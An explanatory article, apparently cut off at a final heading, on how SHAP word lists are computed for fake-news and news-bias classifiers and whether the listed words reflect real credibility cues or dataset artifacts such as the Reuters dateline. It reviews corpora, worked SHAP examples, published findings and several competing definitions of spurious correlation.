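# Whether word-level explanations of news classifiers reveal real cues or spurious topical correlations

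## How does SHAP turn a classifier's verdict into a list of words?

A news classifier is a program that reads the text of a news article and assigns it to a class, such as real or fake, reliable or unreliable, biased or neutral. Researchers train it on thousands of articles already labelled with their class, using an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The program can then classify articles that nobody has labelled. Ghosh (2025) notes in *Explaining News Bias Detection* that newsrooms and fact-checkers are starting to use bias detectors of this kind, and that a wrong flag can affect credibility.

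The classifier outputs a single number, typically the probability that the article is fake, which alone gives an editor nothing to check. Researchers therefore often add a word-level explanation, which assigns each word a share of the verdict. The usual method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) based on an idea from game theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Averaging each word's shares over many articles gives a ranked list with, say, "senator", "police" and "reuters" near the top.

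Such a list can fail in two unrelated ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it is wrong about what the classifier's output depends on. Or it may be faithful, but the words have nothing to do with whether news is credible. For example, if a classifier depends heavily on "reuters", the name of a news agency, a faithful list will put that word at the top, even though it may only identify a publisher. Telling these failures apart requires some knowledge of how the lists are made, starting with the labels.

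### Labels and corpora

To label training articles as fake or real, fact-checkers can judge each one, which is slow and expensive, or researchers can give each article its outlet's rating. According to Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, article-level corpora typically hold about 20,000 to 40,000 articles, while publisher-level ones can exceed a million. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) also argues for outlet ratings because fact-checking verdicts may miss some types of misinformation. However, outlet ratings cause an accurate football report from an unreliable outlet to be labeled unreliable.

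Five corpora recur in this research.

- LIAR, which Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, introduced, holds 12,836 short statements, mostly political, each with one of six truth ratings from an editor at the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.
- ISOT, from the ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria, holds about 45,000 articles; the real ones, according to Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news*, all come from Reuters, and the fake ones from a variety of unreliable sites.
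- FakeNewsNet, the work of Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, has a political part (432 fake and 624 real articles) and a much larger celebrity part (5,323 fake and 16,817 real).
- WELFake merges four earlier datasets into 72,134 articles, 35,028 of them real and 37,106 fake, as its makers explain in *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*.
- NELA-GT is a series of yearly collections with labels for outlets only: 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets in the edition of Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2020), in *NELA-GT-2019*, and 1.78 million from 361 in *NELA-GT-2022* (2022).

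Gruppi and colleagues derive NELA-GT's labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. They label an outlet unreliable if the site lists it as conspiracy or pseudoscience, or scores its factual reporting low or very low. They label it reliable if the score is high or very high, and mixed if the score is mixed.

Kishi and colleagues class ISOT and FakeNewsNet as article-level corpora, but the "real" labels in ISOT and in the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet are in effect outlet labels. One agency supplied every real article in ISOT. For the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet, Shu and colleagues drew the fake stories from GossipCop, a site that scored gossip from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, which left too few true ones, so the team counted every article from the entertainment site E! Online as real. A classifier can therefore predict the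 labels in both corpora by recognizing the publisher.

### From text to a probability

A classifier computes with numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. The simplest approach ignores word order and counts. Raw counts favour words like "the", so most systems use a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). In its basic form, a word's value in an article is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of articles in the corpus and n the number that contain the word. Take a corpus of 10,000 articles. "The" occurs in all of them, and ln(1) is 0, so it drops out. If "reuters" occurs in 1,000, its multiplier is ln(10), about 2.3, and an article that mentions it twice gets a value of 4.6. (Common software smooths the formula and rescales each article, so the values in real studies are usually fractions below 1.)

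Logistic regression then turns these values into a verdict. It gives each word in the vocabulary one weight, multiplies each weight by the word's value in the article, and adds everything up:

log-odds of fake = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

Here x is a word's TF-IDF value, w is its weight, b is a constant and M is the size of the vocabulary. Log-odds express a probability p as ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. Training picks the weights that best fit the labels. This kind of classifier is the easiest to inspect because a word has the same weight in every article.

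A transformer such as BERT is more complicated. Its developers first train it on a lot of general text by hiding words and having it predict them. Researchers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled articles. The model splits text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long row of numbers. Successive layers mix these rows together through a process called attention, so the numbers for "shot" differ between a murder report and a film review. This allows word order, negation and whole phrases to affect the verdict. But words no longer have fixed weights, so anyone who wants to know what "shot" contributed has to infer it from how the model behaves.

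### Scores and splits

Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake, with recall, the share of fake articles that get flagged: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). One of the two bias detectors that Ghosh examined had a precision of 0.9237 and a recall of 0.8014 on sentences from news articles, which gives an F1 of 0.858. A program that flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision, which would lower its F1. Some studies report macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for the fake and real classes.

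A classifier's score depends heavily on which articles the researchers held back for testing. A random split divides one corpus by chance, so the test articles come from the same publishers and cover the same stories as the training articles. In a source-disjoint split, no publisher appears in both the training and test sets, and in a topic-disjoint split, no topic does. A harsher test uses a different corpus. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on 40,415 ISOT articles and got a macro-F1 of 0.999 on the 4,483 that a random split had set aside. The same classifier scored 0.354 on a corpus from the data-science site Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet, where a program that called every article fake would get about 0.20.

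A high score therefore doesn't show that a task is easy or well understood. On LIAR, where statements average 18 tokens and have six possible ratings, Wang's best text-only classifier was right 27% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common rating.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Let the players join the game one by one, record how much the payoff changes as each enters, and average those changes over every possible order of entry. Lundberg and Lee applied this to predictions: the players are the words of an article, and the payoff is the classifier's output. For word i in an article of M words,

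φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every subset S of the other words. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are present, so the last bracket is the change in output when word i is added. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Suppose an article consists of only two words, "police" and "reuters", and the classifier outputs the probability that the article is fake. That output is 0.50 with neither word present, 0.70 with "police" alone, 0.10 with "reuters" alone, and 0.15 with both. SHAP considers both orders in which the words can be added, "police" first or "reuters" first.

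| Order of entry | Change from "police" | Change from "reuters" |
|---|---|---|
| "police" first | 0.50 to 0.70: +0.20 | 0.70 to 0.15: −0.55 |
| "reuters" first | 0.10 to 0.15: +0.05 | 0.50 to 0.10: −0.40 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.125 | −0.475 |

The two values sum to −0.35, which is the prediction minus the baseline (0.15 − 0.50). SHAP values always sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the article and its output for no words at all.

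The SHAP value of +0.125 for "police" is easy to misread. Deleting the word from the full article would lower the output by 0.05, from 0.15 to 0.10, while adding it to an empty article would raise the output by 0.20. The SHAP value lies between these two changes because the effect of "police" depends on whether "reuters" is present, and a single number per word can't show that dependence.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers plus the baseline must equal the output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its number must not fall. The proof assumes that somebody has already chosen the value function, and with it what "absent" means, so it doesn't help with that choice.

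They also checked the result against human judgement. Participants were told that a patient's sickness score is 5 with exactly one of fever and cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. They then divided the score of a patient with both symptoms between fever and cough. The Shapley answer is 1 each, and people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. This is evidence that SHAP values are plausible, meaning that they look sensible to a human reader, for a two-input rule that the participants fully understood. A news classifier may take hundreds of words as input, and nobody understands a fine-tuned transformer as fully as the participants understood that rule.

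### What "absent" means for a word

In the original definition, v(S) is the classifier's expected output given only the words in S, averaged over everything the rest of the article might contain. Nobody can compute this for real prose. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is to treat the words as independent of one another and fill in the missing ones from other articles in the data.

For logistic regression the shortcut makes the whole calculation collapse into one line. Score the article in log-odds and treat a missing word as having its average TF-IDF value. Adding word i then changes the score by its weight times the difference between its actual and its average value, and the change is the same whichever other words are already there. Every term in the Shapley average is equal, so

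φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The baseline is the average output over the data. The paper prints the constant b instead, which breaks the sum rule unless the average values contribute nothing. Suppose "reuters" has a weight of −4, an average value of 0.03 and a value of 0.10 in some article. Its SHAP value is −4 × (0.10 − 0.03) = −0.28, a push towards real. In an article that never mentions Reuters, the SHAP value is −4 × (0 − 0.03) = +0.12, a push towards fake, so absent words get credit too. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, gives an example from film reviews, where the absence of "bad" is often as important as the words that do occur.

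A transformer cannot take an average word as input, so the software hides tokens instead. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* demonstrates this on the sentence "I like this movie." A film-review classifier gives the full sentence log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". The figure falls to 0.60 when "like" and "this" are replaced with mask tokens, the placeholders used in the early training of such networks. Replacing the same words with an ellipsis gives 4.22, so the choice of placeholder can distort the resulting list. *More Than Words* (2021) used the token for unknown vocabulary instead.

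The baseline also changes meaning. According to its documentation, SHAP's text masker produces one masked text for each subset and does not average over other articles. The baseline is then the classifier's output on a row of placeholders, and it can vary with the text. In the film-review tutorial, it is −0.25 for one review and −0.16 for the next. Ghosh writes that a background sample of test sentences set the baseline, but the masker named in the paper does not use such a sample.

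### Keeping the computation affordable

An article of M tokens has 2^M subsets, so twenty tokens require about a million runs of the classifier, and an ordinary news story has hundreds of tokens. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), which surveys the workarounds, points out that exact values are impractical to compute beyond a few tokens. KernelSHAP runs the classifier on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the SHAP values. The regression gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. With ten words, a subset of one or nine words counts seventy times as much as a subset of five. DeepSHAP passes the credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for classifiers made of decision trees.

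For transformers, the software's tutorial uses another method, the partition explainer, which groups neighbouring tokens and hides them together, so it can assign credit to a whole phrase. In one review, the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share a single value of 0.016. Even with this grouping, explaining twenty reviews, each cut to 500 characters, took two and a half minutes. At that pace, explaining the 1.12 million articles in NELA-GT-2019 would take more than three months, which is why researchers who publish word lists explain a small sample.

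LIME, integrated gradients and attention weights are alternatives to SHAP. Like SHAP, LIME hides words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results, but it weights the altered copies by a heuristic measure of how close they are to the original, so its scores may not equal the Shapley values. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) places it among the methods that look inside the model. Attention weights are the proportions in which a transformer mixes information between tokens, so reading them as importance scores skips measuring any effect on the output.

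### From single articles to a ranking

For each article, SHAP gives every token a value. Ghosh adds up the values of the tokens that make up a word. If a tokenizer splits "antisemitic" into three tokens worth +0.10, +0.06 and −0.02, the word gets +0.14. Because the values are additive, the word values still sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

The next step is to average each word's SHAP values over articles, usually after taking their absolute values. A word that adds 0.3 to the classifier's output in half its appearances and subtracts 0.3 in the other half has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 0.3. The absolute average keeps the word on the list but doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the output. Ghosh reports both averages and the number of times each word occurred.

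The choice of denominator is less visible in a finished chart. Ghosh averages over a word's occurrences. With TF-IDF features, every word in the vocabulary has a value in every article, even where the word is absent, and the average normally includes all articles. Take a set of 100 articles in which, for simplicity, absent words count as zero. A word that occurs in one article with a value of 0.40 scores 0.40 by the first method and 0.004 by the second. A word that occurs in fifty articles, at 0.05 each time, scores 0.05 and 0.025. The rare word ranks higher by the first method and the common word by the second, although the SHAP values are identical, so the averaging method alone can distort a list.

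Logistic regression explanations are normally in log-odds, while Ghosh explains probabilities, and the two scales can rank the same words differently. In a review from the SHAP tutorial, "Worth" outweighs "but" on the probability scale (0.164 against −0.114), while "but" outweighs "Worth" in log-odds (−1.739 against 1.247).

*Interpretable Multi-Model Fake News Detection* runs the whole sequence on WELFake, using 80% of the articles for training and 20% for testing. A logistic regression trained on the articles' TF-IDF values classified 96.5% of the test articles correctly. The researchers then computed SHAP values for it and several other classifiers, in one case averaging absolute values over 80 samples. They left out their BERT models because thousands of runs through a network of 110 million parameters exceeded their computing budget. Ghosh explained transformers on single sentences,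 with 237 samples for one classifier and 212 for the other.

The sign of a SHAP value depends on which class the analyst chose to explain, which is easy to lose track of. The SHAP tutorial on logistic regression contradicts itself within two sentences. It says that higher values mean a more negative review, then that words that raise the output make a positive review more likely. In the WELFake study, positive values point to fake in the logistic regression list but to real in the list for one of the neural networks, so a reader who applies the first convention to the second list will misread the direction of every word.

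## Which words appear in these lists, and what have researchers concluded from them?

The published lists contain largely similar words, including political, crime and health terms, words that reveal the publisher, and ordinary words such as "said". Researchers' conclusions vary much more, sometimes within one paper. A list shows only that its words affected one classifier's output on one set of articles.

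### Five classifiers and one corpus

*Interpretable Multi-Model Fake News Detection* allows the closest comparison because it explains five classifiers trained on the same WELFake articles, each at least 94% accurate. Two are the logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The other three are neural networks. The first is a convolutional network, which scans the text for short runs of words. The other two are versions of it, one with an LSTM, a component that reads the text in order and carries information forward, and one that compresses the numbers representing each word.

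| Classifier | Towards real | Towards fake | Towards "Class 0" or the "negative class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | taxes, capitol, terrorist, war | terror, suspect, senator, stop | – |
| XGBoost | taxes | surveillance | – |
| Convolutional network | reuters ) -, said, state | com/ | – |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | – | – | said, york, former, university |
| Convolutional network, compressed | – | – | york, mr., said |

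The researchers interpret the logistic regression's "real" words as the vocabulary of conventional political reporting, and its "fake" words as the style of hyper-partisan or sensational stories. But the two groups are hard to tell apart. "Senator" is as conventional as "capitol", and "terrorist" is no less sensational than "terror". The same descriptions would have fitted equally well if the coefficients' signs had been reversed, so the actual signs do little to support them.

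Near-synonyms can push towards opposite classes because TF-IDF treats words such as "terror" and "terrorist" as unrelated columns. Training can give them opposite weights if, say, one large outlet prefers one form. SHAP also assigns values to absent words, which may contribute to the opposite signs, since a word with a negative weight gets a positive SHAP value in any article that lacks it. If the signs come from a plot of a single article that does not contain "senator", the word's push towards fake would mean that the classifier associates the word with real news.

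For XGBoost, "surveillance" has by far the highest average absolute SHAP value. The researchers describe the top words as a core vocabulary "characteristic of deceptive or sensational content", but add that such patterns may be artifacts of the dataset, WELFake. The average covers 80 of its about 72,000 articles, and the values for "surveillance", "middle" (presumably half of "Middle East") and "weapons" vary widely between articles. The ranking would be the same whether deceptive writers favour the word "surveillance" or the fake articles in WELFake happen to cover spying more often.

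The convolutional network's list is easier to interpret. "Reuters ) -" is what remains of an agency dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", and "com/" is probably part of a web address. The names "trump", "hillary" and "clinton" are also in the top twenty, but their values cluster on both sides of zero. The researchers call "reuters ) -" a source identifier and conclude that their classifiers rely too heavily on spurious cues. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* provides outside evidence for this inference, since it reports that one of the four datasets combined in the corpus is called Reuters.

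"Said" pushes towards real in the convolutional network but has negative values in the other two networks, a contrast the researchers note. The difference may only reflect how the classes are coded. The researchers' logistic regression and convolutional network already use opposite conventions, and they don't say which class is 0 for the other two networks. WELFake's official record gives 0 as fake and 1 as real, but at least one programmer who worked with the file found the reverse and swapped the numbers. If 0 means real in the last two networks, "said" pushes towards real in all three. "York" and "mr." would then make sense too, since *The New York Times* habitually calls men "Mr." If 0 means fake, "said" pushes towards fake in those two networks and can hardly be a stable sign of either class.

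The values are also small in the network with the LSTM, from roughly −0.0025 to 0.0005, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it processes sequences rather than isolated words. If the network outputs a probability, twenty words at −0.0025 would together lower it by only 0.05, and moving it from 0.5 to 0 would take at least 200 such words. A chart of the top twenty words therefore leaves out most of what produced the classification.

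### Other news corpora

A larger experiment used 200,000 NELA-GT articles, half from outlets with very good credibility ratings and half from outlets with very poor ones. A convolutional network limited to 3,000 keywords classified 85.8% of the test articles correctly. The experimenters then computed SHAP values on 10,000 articles and took the median SHAP value for each keyword. A second classifier added up the medians of the keywords in an article and called the article real if the sum was positive. It was right 81.0% of the time, so one score per word, regardless of context, recovers most of the network's accuracy.

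"Capitol", "minister", "prosecutor", "senate" and "lawmaker" had some of the highest scores for real news, while "trending", "click", "jab", "lockdown" and "fauci" pointed to fake. The experimenters suggested that real news covers politics in more formal language and that fake news relies on clickbait. Both are possible, but articles were labelled by outlet, so the scores may only reflect what those outlets cover. Although "senate" pointed to real news here, "senator" pointed to fake in the WELFake logistic regression.

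Phrases such as "rewritten redistributed" also scored high for real news, which the experimenters thought might reflect professional standards. The phrase closely resembles the copyright notice on Associated Press stories, so it can identify a publisher even though the experimenters had excluded outlet names from the list.

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) used SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to colour the words of individual ISOT articles by their influence. They also blanked out the top-ranked words one by one, which reversed their convolutional network's classification after about five words on average and their LSTM's after nearly ten. They conclude that each method "captures meaningful linguistic signal". The blanking shows that the classification depends on those words, but every real article in ISOT comes from Reuters,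 so the signal could be any habit of that agency. One of their examples is a Reuters collection of Donald Trump's tweets that includes the agency's notice that it has not edited them. Siwek and colleagues warn that explanations often reflect correlations in the training data, and that maps of single articles do not generalize to the whole classifier.

Raj, Mukherjee and Zhu (2023), in *True and Fair*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of the transformer BERT, on articles from NELA-GT-2018, with 91.4% accuracy. They collected the 100 words with the highest salience scores for each political leaning and, separately, the 100 most frequent words, then inserted them into articles to try to change the model's classifications. Only 3.8% of these attacks succeeded. Raj and colleagues call their approach naive and suggest that removing or swapping words might work better. Still, a word that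 mattered in its original sentence evidently may have little effect when inserted into another.

### Posts about COVID-19

Health vocabulary dominates the lists from the pandemic. Koloski, Stepišnik-Perdih and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of COVID-19 related Fake News via Neural Stacking*, entered a competition to classify 10,700 English posts from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram as real or fake. One of their classifiers was a gradient boosting model, a relative of XGBoost, and they used SHAP to extract its most important words:

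- for fake posts, "video", "today", "year", "deployment", "trump" and "hypertext transfer protocol";
- for real posts, "https", "covid19", "invoking", "laboratories", "cases" and "coronavirus".

The team had expanded the posts' vocabulary with terms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and "hypertext transfer protocol" is presumably its entry for "http". If so, an old-style web link counts towards fake and a secure one ("https") towards real. That may well have helped in the competition, but the format of a link doesn't show whether the post is true.

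Koloski and colleagues also list the words whose use varied most within each class. These include "number", "total", "new", "tests", "deaths", "states", "confirmed" and "cases" in the real posts, and "cure", "video", "president", "vaccine" and "trump" in the fake posts. The list from the real posts reads like a health authority's daily bulletins, and the list from the fake posts reads like rumours about remedies and politicians. A classifier could do well on this corpus by recognizing bulletins, but it would then probably label a bulletin with invented figures as real. The team draws no conclusion about deceptive language from either pair of lists.

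*Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) examines a classifier trained on data from the same competition and concludes more bluntly that it makes no sense to judge a post's truth by the tokens SHAP ranked highly. The researchers thought the classifier had picked up misprocessed words, strange patterns and biases about named entities. They were judging how plausible the tokens looked, which gives reason for suspicion but does not show by itself that any particular token is spurious.

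The same caution applies when the words look sensible. In *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection* (2023), "consuming", "bleach", "kill" and "virus" push one sentence towards a "fake" label, while "experts" and "say" push another towards "real". However, a doctor's warning against consuming bleach contains the same words as the false advice, and anybody can write "experts say" before a false claim.

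### Loaded words and biased sentences

The lists look different when the labels concern wording. For the BABE dataset, experts labelled sentences from news articles as biased or not, and Ghosh used it to compare two transformers. For the first, called bias-detector, the top words include "boasted", "bloated", "dubious", "antisemitic" and "skeptics". For the second, DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT, which had extra training on news text, they include "heartlessness", "flippantly", "lashed", "antisemitic" and "dubious". Calling a claim "dubious" can slant a sentence, so the word is directly connected to the label, whereas "surveillance" has no such connection to whether an article is true.

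Even so, these lists do not show that the detectors classify sentences well. In bias-detector, false positives (neutral sentences it flagged as biased) had larger average absolute SHAP values than the sentences it flagged correctly. In the other detector, the correctly flagged sentences had the larger values. Ghosh infers that bias-detector finds strong but misleading evidence in neutral text. For example, "illegal" pushed predictions towards "biased" both in correct detections (0.349) and in false positives (0.140).

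The comparison shows that large SHAP values do not make a verdict correct, but a large value can also be evidence against the verdict. "Said", "tuesday" and "could" were among the top words in bias-detector's false positives, yet their values were negative, meaning they pushed the detector away from a verdict of bias. An average of absolute values still counts them as strong evidence. Ghosh suggests that the detector may have responded to interactions or context that word-level values miss. A simpler explanation is that many small positive values may have outweighed a few large negative ones, or the baseline may already have been high. Sentence length could also matter, because the same total spread over fewer words gives a larger average per word.

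The samples are also small, with 37 false positives for bias-detector and 12 for the other detector. Ghosh gives their false positive rates as 15.6% and 5.7%, but these are the shares of false positives among the sentences chosen for explanation (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of about 1,000 sentences, of which about 441 were neutral. The usual false positive rate is the share of neutral sentences wrongly flagged as biased, which would be about 8.4% for bias-detector and 2.7% for the other detector. The other detector still produces fewer false positives, but it also misses more of the biased sentences.

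### Why deceptive news might have its own vocabulary

One reasonable argument for reading word lists as evidence about credibility is that linguists and computer scientists expected deceptive news to differ in wording, and found differences, before anyone applied SHAP to these classifiers. In *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues compared trusted news agency and newspaper articles with satire, hoaxes and propaganda from seven unreliable sites. They counted words from ready-made lists, so they had chosen the categories before looking at the results. Swear words were 7 times as frequent in the unreliable articles, second-person pronouns such as "you" 6.7 times, and strongly subjective words 1.5 times. Numbers were only 0.43 times as frequent, and words about money 0.57 times.

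These differences have plausible explanations. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that editors at trusted outlets remove language that sounds too personal, and that words of hearing, which were twice as common in trusted news, may appear there because reporters cite primary sources. If so, a list that ranks "said" high among the words for real news could reflect a real journalistic practice. *This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) also found stylistic differences in three datasets. Fake articles had simpler, more repetitive bodies and were more similar to satire than to real news. The structure of their titles, including the use of proper nouns, also helped distinguish them from real articles.

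The published SHAP lists, however, only weakly support this argument, because many of the expected differences could not appear in them. Both the WELFake study and the 3,000-keyword experiment removed stop words, the very common words that programmers discard as uninformative, and standard lists of stop words include "you" and "I". The words that remain are largely nouns and names, which favours topics. Repetition and title structure could not appear either, because they are not properties of single words.

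Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier on words and short phrases, with similar results. Their category counts were about style, but the phrases with the highest weights for trusted news were often places and times, such as "washington" and "on monday". For hoaxes they included "liberals" and "trump" alongside the more dramatic "breaking", and for propaganda "vaccines" and "syria" alongside "truth" and "freedom". The classifier sorted articles into four types, with an F1 of 0.91 on articles from outlets it had seen in training and 0.65 on articles from new ones, against 0.26 for random guessing. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to other outlets, though we can't tell from the weights which words were responsible.

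The stylistic differences also vary by topic, which a single list doesn't show. In *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, Francis (2024) compared 41,172 articles on five topics, each split equally between credible and non-credible publishers. She measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, where 0.8 counts as large. Verbs of speaking, such as "say" and "claim", were much more common in credible news about the economy (d = 1.20) and health (0.67), but more common in non-credible news about sports. Adjectives were more common in non-credible economic news but less common in non-credible sports news.

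A word like "said" could therefore indicate credible news in one corpus and non-credible news in another, depending on the mix of topics, even if every SHAP value were correct. Francis recommends adapting classifiers to specific topics. The articles she compared came from only six credible and seven non-credible publishers, so some of the differences may reflect those publishers' house styles.

Some recent classifiers use features that are closer to journalistic practice than single words. *FakeSpotter* (2026) applies SHAP to coded features of style and sourcing. In short texts, referential support had the largest negative values, which in that study push the prediction towards true. This feature is easier to connect with credibility than "taxes" or "war", because careful writers support their claims with references on any topic. However, writers can also cite bad sources, and the ranking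 of features differed between short and long texts.

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) combines a numerical representation of the text with information about genre, topic and persuasion techniques. It compares average absolute SHAP values for these groups of features under several ways of dividing the corpus into training and held-out articles. With a random split, the text representation contributed most. When the researchers split the articles by credibility, the persuasion features contributed comparatively the most, and splits by source or political leaning gave mixed results. The explanation method and classifier design were the same throughout, so which features mattered most depended on how the researchers split the corpus.

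## What makes a word a real cue to credibility and not a spurious one?

Readers of a word list tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the list is faithful to the classifier. The second is whether the cue the classifier depends on is valid, meaning that it is related to credibility outside the training corpus. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no, as four invented classifiers illustrate.

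| | The classifier depends on a valid cue | The classifier depends on a spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful list | It depends on whether claims have a named source, and "according" and "spokesman" top the list. The reader rightly trusts it. | It depends on the Reuters dateline, and "reuters" tops the list. The reader can spot the problem. |
| Unfaithful list | It depends on named sources, but "police" and "monday" top the list. The reader rejects a good classifier. | It depends on the Reuters dateline, but "according" and "spokesman" top the list. The reader trusts a bad classifier. |

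When a faithful list has "reuters" at the top, the fault is in the classifier or its training data, not in SHAP. A researcher who then tries other explanation methods until the words look sensible may end up with an unfaithful list that hides the fault. *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (2022) compares SHAP values with logistic regression weights and reports shortcomings in SHAP's explanations of text, so unfaithful lists are a practical concern.

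Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw a related distinction between two ways SHAP can fill in absent inputs. If it treats the inputs as independent, the values are "true to the model", and an input that the model ignores gets zero. If it fills in absent inputs based on what usually accompanies the present ones, the values are "true to the data", and an ignored input can get credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The second method gave credit to body mass index, which correlates with these inputs, even though the model had no access to it. Similarly, the second method could give credit to "washington" in a classifier that uses only "reuters", because the two words appear together in datelines.

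Values that are true to the data can be better for learning about the world. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, these values identified more of the 40 than values that are true to the model did. But a news classifier's data is a corpus that somebody assembled. A word list that perfectly reflected the correlations in ISOT would still have "reuters" near the top, because every real article in that corpus came from Reuters.

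### Rival definitions of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for instance because a third factor drives both quantities. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so a forecaster could use the brightness of the night to help predict the tide, even though the correlation is spurious in this sense.

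Machine learning researchers rarely apply the causal definition, which Bell and Wang found in only 12 of 287 papers. More often, researchers call a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is something a human would not use (53). These standards can conflict for a single word. A classifier that depends on "reuters" may fail on articles from other publishers, which makes the word spurious by the most common standard. But many people would more readily believe a story from a news agency, so the word is not spurious by the standard of human use.

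In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a much stricter definition. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. If the classes are evenly split across all examples, they should also be evenly split among the examples that contain any given word. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or negated and judges the whole sentence.

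To model how real datasets depart from this ideal, they imagine a collector who throws some examples away. If the collector discards a fraction r of the examples that combine a word with one label, the other label's share among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r). Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the share back to one half. To detect the departure, Gardner and colleagues compute

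z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

where p is the observed share and n the number of examples with the word. With their significance level and a vocabulary of 28,000 words, a word counts as an artifact once z passes about 5. In a large, balanced news corpus, a word that occurs in 100,000 articles would pass that mark if just 50.8% of them were fake. Almost every common word would then be spurious, so the definition can't tell the words on a list apart. Gardner and colleagues also concede that "amazing" is useful if the goal is simply to classify reviews accurately.

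*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties of a word: whether it helps to predict the label (informativeness), and whether the label stays the same when someone changes the word (invariance). Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 75% of sentences about pizza are positive and 75% of sentences about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then helps to predict a positive label, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" leaves the sentence positive. Eisenstein considers words that combine informativeness with invariance the real threat, because reviewers elsewhere may prefer sushi.

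"Amazing" is informative too, but changing it to "greasy" reverses the label. A word can also matter without being informative. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "not" doesn't predict the label by itself, yet deleting it can reverse a sentence's meaning. We can't tell these cases apart from word counts, so Eisenstein concludes that calling a cue spurious requires knowledge of the subject.

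Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use word edits to define two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label would change it to that label. In a film review, "Titanic" scores zero on both. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus sufficiency, but they admit that this may make every word spurious, since context can alter any word's effect. Their distinction between irrelevant words and necessary but insufficient ones is more useful than this definition.

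Editing tests are harder to apply to news than to reviews. If a true report says that police arrested three people on Monday, replacing "police" with "nurses" or "Monday" with "Tuesday" makes it false. Nearly every factual word is therefore necessary to a true report, while changing one word of a false report usually leaves it false. When articles are labeled by outlet, no edit to the text can change the label, so every word has zero necessity and zero sufficiency. The test gives a clear result mainly for publisher traces, since deleting "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" doesn't affect whether a report is true.

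Eisenstein notes that the label can also be a cause of the text, in which case one should ask whether a different label would have led to different words. For news, this means asking whether a writer who cared less about accuracy would have used the word more or less often when covering the same story for the same outlet. The answer is presumably no for "police" but may well be yes for "according to". Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can compare articles that share a topic and a publisher. A feature is a credibility cue if it stays tied to credibility in that comparison, and it is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data only because of how researchers collected those data.

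Corpora with outlet-level labels do not allow the full comparison, because every article from a publisher has the same label. The next best option is to compare many reliable outlets with many unreliable ones, so that no single house style can explain the difference.

### The word "police" in 1,000 articles

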